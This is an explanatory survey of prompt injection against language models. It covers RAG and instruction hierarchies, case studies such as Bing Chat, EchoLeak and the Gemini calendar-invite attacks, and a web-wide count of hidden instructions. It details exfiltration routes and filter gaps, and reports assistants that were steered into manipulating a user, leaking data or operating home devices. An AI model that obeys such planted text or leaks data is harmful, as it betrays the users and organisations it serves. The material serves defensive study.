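# Untrusted text in the context window: how user input, web pages and documents steer language models

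## How untrusted text enters a model's context

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chat assistants, coding assistants and search engines that write their own answers all run on such models. The context window is all the text a model reads before it writes its next words. In most products, this text comes from several people. The developer who built the product writes rules, and the user types a question. Very often the software also fetches web pages, emails or files written by someone else, because a model on its own has only what it learned in training.

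Untrusted text is text in the context whose author the developer cannot vouch for. It includes fetched pages and files, the output of other programs, and what the user types. Most of it is harmless, and the product would be much less useful without it. But the model receives the rules, the question and the fetched pages together, so any of them can change what it writes next, or what it does if it is an agent that can browse, send mail or run code. People have used this on purpose since 2022, but a page written without models in mind can also change the answer by accident.

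### One question about returns

Suppose a customer asks an online shoe shop's assistant, "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" The model's training probably didn't cover this shop's current policy, so the developer uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and places them in the context, and the model uses them to answer. A research team at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method's security.

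Before the customer arrives, the developer gathers a corpus, the collection of documents that the assistant may draw on. Here it consists of the shop's policy pages, product descriptions and customer reviews. Software splits the corpus into chunks, perhaps a paragraph each, that are short enough to keep the main point clear but long enough to make sense. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

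When a question comes in, the retriever turns it into a vector too and looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The retriever keeps the k best matches, in many systems after another model has re-ranked the candidates. Other retrievers match words instead of vectors. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used BM25, a standard retriever of this type, to pick five paragraphs per question from the 20,464,398 in its copy of English Wikipedia.

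With k = 3, the shoe shop's retriever might select the returns policy, a help page on refunds, and a review by a customer who had trouble sending back worn boots. It scores texts by how closely they resemble the question, without checking who wrote them or whether they are true.

An and colleagues write the last step as a formula:

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here q is the query (the customer's question), D is the set of retrieved documents, d₁ to d_k, and i is the instruction, for example to answer only from the documents. G is the language model and r is its response. The sign ⊕ stands for the template that joins the parts into one input. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

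G takes a single input, which contains the shop's rule, the policy page and the customer's complaint. Nothing in the formula gives i precedence over D. If the assistant correctly answers that worn shoes cannot be returned, that is because the model gave the policy page more weight than the complaint. This weighting must come from the model's training or from how the developer formats the input.

### Who may command what

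Software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source, such as system, user, assistant or tool. A template turns this list into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, notes that all language models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens". An older Hugging Face guide, *Templates for Chat Models*, explains that control tokens between the messages mark where each begins and whose it is. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, the role name sits between two special tokens, followed by the message and a closing token. Other model families are trained with different markers, and a developer who uses the wrong ones gets noticeably worse answers.

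Role tokens mark the difference between the developer's instructions and material for the model to summarise or translate, so the claim in *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) that nothing inside the sequence separates them goes a little too far. But the tokens cannot enforce that difference, and a model has to learn from training what a "tool" label implies. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models go by how a passage sounds rather than by its label.

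OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on what the labels are meant to imply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts first a set of rules that nobody can override. System messages, which only OpenAI writes, come next, followed by the developer's messages and then the user's. Tool outputs, attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, makes similar distinctions. It calls developers "operators", whom Claude should treat like a relatively trusted manager, and says Claude should treat users like relatively trusted adult members of the public. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and any instructions in them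 have no authority over Claude.

Such a ranking is usually called an instruction hierarchy. Developer text outranks user text, and the model may use retrieved text only as information. In the shoe shop, the customer may ask for a shorter answer or a reply in French, but may not cancel the developer's rule against promising refunds. The assistant can mention from the review that another buyer had trouble with a return, but it should not follow any instructions the review contains.

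The ranking has exceptions. Anthropic does not let operators turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is talking to. A higher-ranking party can also lend some of its authority to a document. In an example from OpenAI, a developer pastes a customer's communication preferences into the context and tells the model to follow them only in matters of style. The preferences tell the model to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. If the customer asks for free shipping, the model should refuse but still end its reply with a thank-you. With coding assistants, this permission is often implied, since a user who asks for a new feature normally expects the assistant to follow the instructions in the project's own files. A model should therefore give retrieved text no authority by default, but it has to judge which instructions its user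 would want it to follow.

All this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully match the document. The company revised it in August 2026, but the *Model Release Notes* list changes mostly on other matters, such as teenage users and false premises. Developers can train a model to respect the hierarchy more reliably, but as Rijo notes, the ranking is a preference rather than a strict separation.

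### Injection, jailbreak and poisoning

The term prompt injection dates from September 2022 (a prompt is the text that someone gives a model to work from). On the 11th, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. According to Rijo, the company Preamble had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI that May, calling it "command injection".

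Willison, an independent researcher, compared prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor typed into a query, and if the visitor typed a command, the database executes it. The standard remedy is to send the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data through separate inputs too, but in an April 2023 note he wrote that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architectures of the time.

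In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. OpenAI's example is a visitor who orders a car dealer's assistant to forget its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in material that a model will read while working for someone else. A rival might post a review on the shoe shop's site containing an instruction for any language model to send customers elsewhere. The customer who asked about returns never sees it and has done nothing unusual. Kai Greshake and five co-authors described this kind of attack in February 2023, according to Rijo, and it has since become the main worry.

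The distinction depends on who wrote the instruction, which the role label does not always show. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity into the chat and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line asks the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The whole message is labeled "user," but the user did not write that line and probably did not read it. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd line, and ask the user about it.

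A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, someone might reword a request for a phishing website until the model supplies one. The one-dollar car is not a jailbreak in this sense, because selling cars is harmless and the attacker wants to get past the shop's rules rather than the model's safety training. Usage varies, and Rijo also counts attempts to get round a content rule as direct injection.

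Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a corpus in order to change the answers drawn from it. For example, someone could add a page to the shoe shop's help section that falsely gives the returns period as two days. According to Mu and colleagues, such a page must meet two conditions to change an answer. It must resemble the customer's question closely enough for the retriever to place it among the top k, and once in the context it must mislead the model, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The page needs no instructions to do this, but if it contains a hidden one, it is also an injection, because poisoning refers to how text gets in and injection to what it does there.

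### Two questions to ask of every case

These names cover only attacks, but text can also influence a model when nobody intended it to, such as an email that happens to contain an instruction or a message from an upset customer. We can classify all of these cases by whether anyone intended the effect and whether the text gives an order, supplies information, or only sets a tone.

| | Someone intended the effect | Nobody intended it |
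|---|---|---|
| **Order** | A rival hides an order to language models in a product review. | A user pastes in an email for a summary. It asks its human recipient to confirm a booking, and the assistant confirms it. |
| **Information** | Someone plants a help page with a false returns period. | A model turns an encyclopedia passage on how police track cars into advice on escaping them. |
| **Tone** | A customer feigns despair to get a refund that the rules exclude. | A user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works. |

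"Intended" refers to the text and its effect on the model, not to whether everyone involved meant well. An and colleagues found the police passage, for example, while asking harmful questions of models that could draw on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs. Someone who asks such a question in earnest may mean harm, but the paragraph's author did not, and nobody planted the paragraph.

The model also can't detect intention, because it receives the same tokens whether or not someone planted the text deliberately. OpenAI accordingly warns of "malicious or accidental instructions" and asks for the same caution with both. The distinction matters more to people building defences, because catching attackers doesn't prevent accidents, and a filter that removes every instruction from a web page would still leave the false returns period in the text.

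The line between information and tone is the least clear. Emotional framing here means wording that adds feeling to a request or document without changing the facts the task depends on. The refund depends on the date of purchase and the condition of the shoes, and despair changes neither. The threatened job is slightly less straightforward because it is a fact about the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) treats it as a sign of stress that Claude might notice and consider addressing, though it doesn't change the code. OpenAI describes a harder case, in which a user insists that thousands of people will die unless the model drops a rule. If true, this would be vital information, but without evidence it is mostly pressure, and OpenAI tells its models not to let it affect how they interpret higher-ranking rules.

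### Two rates, and why they do not compare

Most studies of these effects report one of two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieved the stated goal. The unsafe-response rate is the share of answers to harmful questions that a judge marks as unsafe. Researchers can measure this second rate without trying to trick the model. An and colleagues, for example, asked 5,592 harmful questions and had another model, Llama Guard 2, classify the answers.

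Comparing such success rates usually doesn't show that one model is safer than another, or one attack stronger, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The most obvious reason is that the attacks have different goals. One may try to get an agent to forward a stranger's mail, while another tries to get a chatbot to repeat a false returns period, and a 40% success rate on the first has no fixed relation to 40% on the second.

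The number of tries matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, a model from 2023, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The method that scored 31% got one response per question, while the other got 392 and needed only one success among them. If a method works on a question only once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered harmful questions to a smaller Llama 2 model fifty times each, with the randomness of its output turned up, they reached an 83% success rate without any jailbreak. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary from one try to the next.

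The choice of questions also affects the unsafe-response rate. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any provider's rules forbid. Answering that request is reasonable, but it counts as an unsafe response.

Then there is the judge, usually another model, which makes mistakes of its own. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study should expect to observe is

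TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the observed rate comes out at 60%. With 76% and 16%, it comes out at 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, and the whole difference lies in the judge.

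Comparisons within a single study are more reliable if the questions, the judge and the number of tries stay fixed. An and colleagues compared eleven models this way, with and without retrieved documents, although they also had to change the instruction when they added the documents. Even then, a judge may err more often on some kinds of answers than others. Chouldechova and colleagues report that jailbreak researchers rarely check whether their judge is equally accurate on every model they test.

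## Commands hidden in web pages and mail: from Bing Chat to company assistants

In early 2023, Microsoft and other companies were connecting chat assistants to web search, so the assistants began to read pages that neither the user nor the developer had written. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that whoever wrote such a page could steer the assistant. Their experiments were informal and involved no real users. Two years later, other researchers used the same idea to extract internal data from Microsoft's office assistant with a single email.

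### Bing Chat and the journalist

Greshake and colleagues ran many of their tests on mock applications they built with OpenAI's GPT-4 and an older model, text-davinci-003. The applications let the model search, open web addresses, read and send mail, look up contacts and keep notes, but all the pages and messages were fake. The researchers also tested two real products, GitHub Copilot and Bing Chat. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers kept the doctored pages on their own computers to avoid exposing anyone else, and put the instructions in a part of the page that browsers don't display.

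In one demonstration, the imagined attacker was a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers. A researcher played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans, what work they did, and, on hearing that they were a journalist, whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community. The link's address contained a code made from the name, so a click would have delivered the name to whoever ran the site. The hidden text had only set the goal of persuading the user without raising suspicion, and Bing Chat made up the small talk and the community on its own.

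The paper listed six kinds of possible harm: information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of availability. Most of the demonstrations were simple. Bing Chat told the user they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account, and in another test it denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. A mock mail assistant forwarded the malicious message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same. Another mock assistant saved the malicious instruction in its notes and followed it again when it read them in a later session. GitHub Copilot was harder to steer, and the injections worked much less well inside larger programs.

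Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates, which they thought difficult for conversations that change with every reply, but they reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. They noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but followed the same sort of text when it came from a web page, apparently because its filter checked only user input. The researchers informed OpenAI and Microsoft, and wrote that effective defences were lacking. They also wanted to test Microsoft 365 Copilot but had no access to it.

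### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot (a different product from GitHub Copilot) answers employees' questions. It is a RAG system like the shoe shop's, except that it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email them, and Copilot may later retrieve that email along with the organisation's own material.

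In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that works on AI security, found that this was enough to make Copilot leak data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the company's own account, in which the attack goes roughly as follows:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions.
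2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the retriever selects part of the email as relevant.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information from its context and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes that information.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and so sends the address, with the information in it, to the attacker's server.

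Microsoft had defences along this route, and each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email was worded like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetched other addresses on request. Copilot normally cites its sources, but it followed an instruction to leave the email out of its citations.

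The attack needed no click because browsers load images automatically. Aim's first version used an ordinary link, which the employee would have had to follow. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that also needed a click, in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the inbox and put what it found in a link. Researchers reported that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. The term "zero-click" slightly overstates how little EchoLeak requires of the employee, who must still ask Copilot something that brings up the email. Aim made this more likely by covering several ordinary office subjects in the email.

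Anything in Copilot's context at that moment could leak, including the conversation so far, the documents it had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The context holds less than the whole mailbox, but Copilot fetches what is relevant to the question, so if an employee asked about a confidential project, the confidential material could leak.

According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began repairs in the spring, deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, and published the flaw on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). It is less clear whether customers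 could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email, according to Aim Security's question-and-answer page *EchoLeak*.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

While Microsoft was working on its fix, Google received a similar report from Nassi, Cohen and Yair, who had steered its Gemini assistants with text in calendar invitation titles, email subject lines and shared documents (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). An attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided the victim's calendar settings allowed the invitation.

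The assistant consisted of a main model that planned the work and specialised agents for tasks such as handling the calendar, mail and home devices. Google had prevented these agents from starting one another, but the calendar agent passed meeting titles to the main model, which could start any agent. In a typical demonstration, the user asked about the week's meetings and later thanked the assistant for the answer. The assistant then opened the apartment's windows or turned on the boiler. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the user has to do something, but only something people do every day.

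Other invitations deleted a calendar entry, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, or revealed the phone's approximate location. Two of the tests stole data in the same sense as EchoLeak. In one, the phone's browser opened a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, and in the other the address contained the subject of an email. The researchers ran all of these tests on their own accounts.

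The paper describes 14 scenarios and reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, though its own list puts ten of the 14 in that range, which would be 71%. The percentage summarises the researchers' ratings, which combine a likelihood score with the worst expected impact on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. It isn't an attack success rate, and the paper gives none. The scenarios also differ in how much evidence supports them. The computer worm, for example, is one that Nassi and colleagues think an attacker could build from the email leak.

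They reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. By late June, Google had added confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although Google had seen the attacks on video. Google's June post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists calendar invites among the places where attackers may hide malicious instructions.

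### An agent with company files and web search

EchoLeak and the Gemini attacks each involved one company's product, so they don't show how much depends on the model. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), Rall, Bauer and colleagues from the University of Augsburg and the companies Smart Labs AI and Open Hippo built an agent and ran it with different models. The agent could fetch web pages and search an internal knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha".

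The user asked for a summary of a blog post. The post was an extract from Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence, with added text in white on a white background. If the agent followed that text, it looked up the secret and requested a web address containing it, and the researchers' server recorded the request. The researchers had 89 versions of the hidden text and ran each in its original form and in 11 altered forms, such as a translation or an encoding. This gave 1,068 attempts per model, each made once.

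| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | not published | 72.4% |
| Mercury | not published | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.8 | 8.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 70.6 | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not published | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not published | 0.0% |
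| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.0% |

These are some of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. With 1,068 attempts, a rate of 0.0% means the attack never worked, and 0.1% means it worked once. One version of DeepSeek's chat model had a rate of 1.4%, or about 15 successful attempts. Even a low rate is a risk, because an attacker who finds one text that works can use it again.

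Rall and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its resistance. In the table, the larger model did better in the Llama, Hermes and gpt-oss families but much worse in the Qwen3 family. Models from the same provider tended to have similar rates, so the researchers credited training. They point to OpenAI, which trains its models on examples where low-ranked text, such as a tool's output, conflicts with higher-ranked instructions.

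This explanation seems plausible insofar as OpenAI's models did resist nearly everything. But the study didn't compare versions of one model with and without such training. It also recorded only whether the secret arrived, so a model that ignored the hidden text got the same score as one that started following its instructions but made a mistake. This limitation matters most for the small and older models near the bottom of the full list.

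The unaltered texts succeeded a little over 12% of the time across all models, more often than the altered ones. Alterations might still help an attacker get past a filter, but the agent in the study had none. The researchers also sent the agent directly to the doctored page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the page into the search results. Several of the most successful texts had been public since 2023. Help Net Security's article about the study, *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*, explains that many defences screen only what the user types, so they miss instructions in a page. Bing Chat's filter had the same gap in 2023.

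### Three conditions for theft

On the day EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) wrote that researchers had already found attacks of this kind in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", in which a system reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can send data out. Theft needs all three, so removing any one stops it, even if the model still obeys the planted instruction.

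| Case | Untrusted text | Private data within reach | Way out | Condition the repair removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | An open web page | What the user says in the chat | A link the user clicks | None reported at the time |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email from outside | Copilot's context | An image that loads automatically | Mainly the way out |
| Gemini, 2025 | Invitation titles and email subjects | Meetings and mail | A web address opened on the phone | The way out, unless the user approves |
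| Augsburg agent, 2025 | A blog post | The internal knowledge base | A web request by the agent | None, as this was a test system |

Reddy and Gujral report that, in response to EchoLeak, Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. They also mention new options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, which would remove the untrusted text itself rather than just the links and images in it. Google's classifiers also work on the untrusted text, but they only reduce the chance that an instruction gets through.

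Companies have a practical reason to concentrate on stopping data from leaving. An office assistant must read mail or company files to be of much use, but it loses almost nothing if it can't load images from strangers' servers. Microsoft (2025) explained in July that it does not count on blocking every injection. It tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no damage, partly by blocking known ways of sending data out. Unlike a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong, such a block works every time, whatever the model writes.

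In June 2026 Microsoft patched SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the security company Varonis had found. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), one click on a crafted search link could expose emails, files and two-factor login codes, and the data left through images that Bing fetched. Bing was on the list of approved image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier.

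The three conditions also apply only to data theft. An attack that opens someone's windows needs no private data and sends nothing out, so the relevant safeguard is that Google's assistant asks the user to confirm before it acts. General defences of both kinds have developed a good deal since these repairs.

### Demonstrations and victims

None of these cases has a confirmed victim. Greshake and colleagues and the Augsburg team used staged material, and Nassi and colleagues tested their attacks on themselves. The public record for EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a June 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". Aim Security wrote that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. WinBuzzer found no public evidence of active exploitation when SearchLeak became known. Engadget's August 2025 report on the Gemini work,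 *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, described real attacks by indirect injection as "exceedingly rare".

This is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attack. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, would have left even fewer traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it may have left no trace in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

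Criminals have stolen real data through "skills", packages of instructions and files that users can install to teach some agents a task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that malicious skills in a campaign known as ClawHavoc harvested passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data, and that a campaign in July 2026 targeted software developers' credentials. The victims had installed the malicious skills themselves, and an agent is supposed to follow the skills its user installs. The thefts are therefore weak evidence about how often an attack through a stranger's email or web page succeeds, but they show that criminals now find agents worth attacking.

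## A survey of hidden instructions on 1.2 billion web addresses

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, so those cases are poor evidence of what is already on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that other people had put there. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers such as shop.example.com). From that search and two smaller sources, they confirmed 15,387 instructions to language models on 11,722 pages. Most were requests for nonsense rather than money or secrets, and the models the researchers tested seldom followed the instructions.

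### Finding and checking the instructions

The researchers' main source was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Running a language model over that much text would have been too expensive, so they compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and searched for all of them at once.

This produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, documentation and news articles that quote such phrases without addressing any model. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected examples in a browser, and kept only text that functions as an instruction to a model. That left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The reviewers did not examine matches in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends with a page, but counted them all as genuine because such phrases have no ordinary use there. The assumption seems reasonable, but 5,408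 of the 12,075 instances depend on it.

The other 3,312 instances came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers retrieved only material that already matched a phrase, so these instances can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The Common Crawl data gives a rate of about eight pages per million (9,676 in 1.2 billion). The website trackr.live calls the result "a floor rather than a census", because the search could find only known phrasings. The search would also miss most instructions in other languages, in images, behind a login, or on pages that a site shows only to AI agents.

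Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances into 363 templates, each a group of nearly identical wordings, and found that 54 templates cover 95% of them. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 instances. An operator can put an instruction on every page of a site by adding one line to the server's settings, so many instances need not mean many authors. Five of the ten most common templates appeared on only one or two hosts each, and together these hosts supplied 4,274 instances, over a quarter of the total. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the study, almost always once per host. Most of these hosts must have come from Censys, since Common Crawl yielded only 285 hosts. The 1,018 hosts could belong to many people or to a single operator.

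The researchers report that 99% of the instances they found try to replace the model's task outright. Their search method probably exaggerates this uniformity, because many of the search phrases were of exactly that type, and a subtler attempt at persuasion might not have matched any of them. The instructions tend to stay online. Where the researchers could find an archived copy of a page from a year earlier, 66% of those pages already contained an instruction.

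### Why a model reads what people cannot see

A web page arrives as HTML, which is text with markup, and the browser applies style rules that set the colour, size and position of each part. Many AI products instead pass the page through a text extractor, which keeps the words and ignores the styling. White text on a white background and paragraphs that the rules tell the browser not to display then look like any other text. The trick is older than language models, and Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners once used white-on-white text to climb the search rankings.

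*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test using a fake council page about bin collections, which Saxton published with six instructions to AI assistants, five of them out of sight. One asked the assistant to say that the £52 subscription was free. The extractor dropped the two instructions in an HTML comment and an image description, and passed the other four to the model as ordinary page text. The assistant gave the right price on all three routes Saxton tried, listed the four instructions as untrusted, and acted on none of them. The test covered only one page and one person's home system, but it shows that extraction removes text from some hiding places and not others.

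About 70% of the survey's instances sat in parts of a page that browsers never display: 7,887 in HTTP headers, 1,996 in structured data meant mainly for search engines, 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata. An ordinary text extractor would discard most of these too. They reach a model only when software passes on the full HTML or the server's whole response, which coding agents sometimes do. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found that an everyday task such as checking whether a site was up could expose Claude models to the headers.

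The remaining 4,608 instances were in the main body of the page, where an extractor would normally keep them. When Khodayari and colleagues tried to load these pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the instructions were gone and 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the rest, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The hidden group included text whose contrast with its background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so some of it may just be hard to read.

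### Attack, defence or protest

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instances by purpose. One instance can have several purposes, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protection of content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
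| Detection of bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Promotion of a job candidate (part of reputation) | 48 | 23 | Give this applicant top marks |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, and protection and bot detection as defensive. But of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had a disruptive instruction and 1,795 a protective one, so at least 1,617 had both. Sometimes a single text is both disruptive and protective. One example asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author seems to be protesting against scraping, the automated copying of web pages, partly by spoiling the scraper's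 output.

Most of the instructions seem meant to protect the sites they appear on. Site operators were responsible for 81% of the Common Crawl instances, and the usual targets were crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. Operators can already object through robots.txt, a standard file that lists what automated visitors may fetch, but compliance is voluntary and agents built on language models don't always respect it. Khodayari and colleagues take the hidden instructions as a sign that site owners need a better and enforceable way to state their terms.

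A hidden instruction is a poor substitute because it affects any model that reads the page, whether the model is working for a company that collects training data or for someone who wants a summary of one article. If the model returns random numbers, the person who wanted a summary just doesn't get one. But 157 instances contained more destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables, and an agent able to carry them out could do serious damage to someone who had no part in the dispute. Whether an instruction is an attack therefore depends on what would happen if a model obeyed it, and to whom, as well as on the author's motive.

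By that standard, bot detection is the easiest to defend. Some employers include an instruction in job advertisements for any AI writing an application to use a particular phrase, which exposes automated applications without burdening human applicants. Applicants use the same technique against employers' screening software. In one example, an applicant hid text requesting a perfect score for themselves and a deduction for every rival. This would harm the other applicants, though people may sympathise with someone whose application no human reads.

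Some text addressed to AI systems is helpful. Saxton found a software vendor's documentation that told AI readers to fetch an index file first. Following that advice would usually help the user, so a model shouldn't treat every such instruction as hostile.

### What 13 models did with them

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 distinct ones, each with a page where it appeared, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials: plain text, HTML, the raw response including its headers, and a "snapshot", a structured description that software generates from the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

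| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three models with at most 8 billion parameters had the highest rate, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format. Across all formats, the small models complied in 4.2% of trials, the large open models in 1.2%, and the medium-sized models and the two closed models in 0.6% for each group.

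The researchers' explanation is that a model reading HTML can see where an instruction sits. A sentence inside a comment or an invisible element looks suspicious, but plain text removes that clue. Errors complicate the comparison, because HTML and raw responses are long and often exceeded what a model could read. But excluding the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and snapshots caused few errors but had equally low compliance. The explanation therefore seems plausible, though snapshots may also omit some hidden text, leaving the model no instruction to follow. The plain-text figure has a similar problem, because plain text omits headers and any instructions in them.

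Models flagged the instructions more often than they followed them. The closed models flagged an injection in 25.1% of trials and the small models in 4.8%. In six trials, a model flagged the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

A rate of 3.9% poses little risk to someone reading ordinary pages. With eight such pages per million, an assistant that summarised random pages as plain text would follow an instruction about once in three million pages. A crawler that summarised all 1.2 billion would do so nearly 400 times. These figures are rough because the trials gave every distinct wording equal weight, whereas a few templates dominate the real web. Agents also don't read pages at random. Someone targeting a particular victim would try to get the right agent to read the page. Whether a planted page is retrieved for a given question is a separate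 problem.

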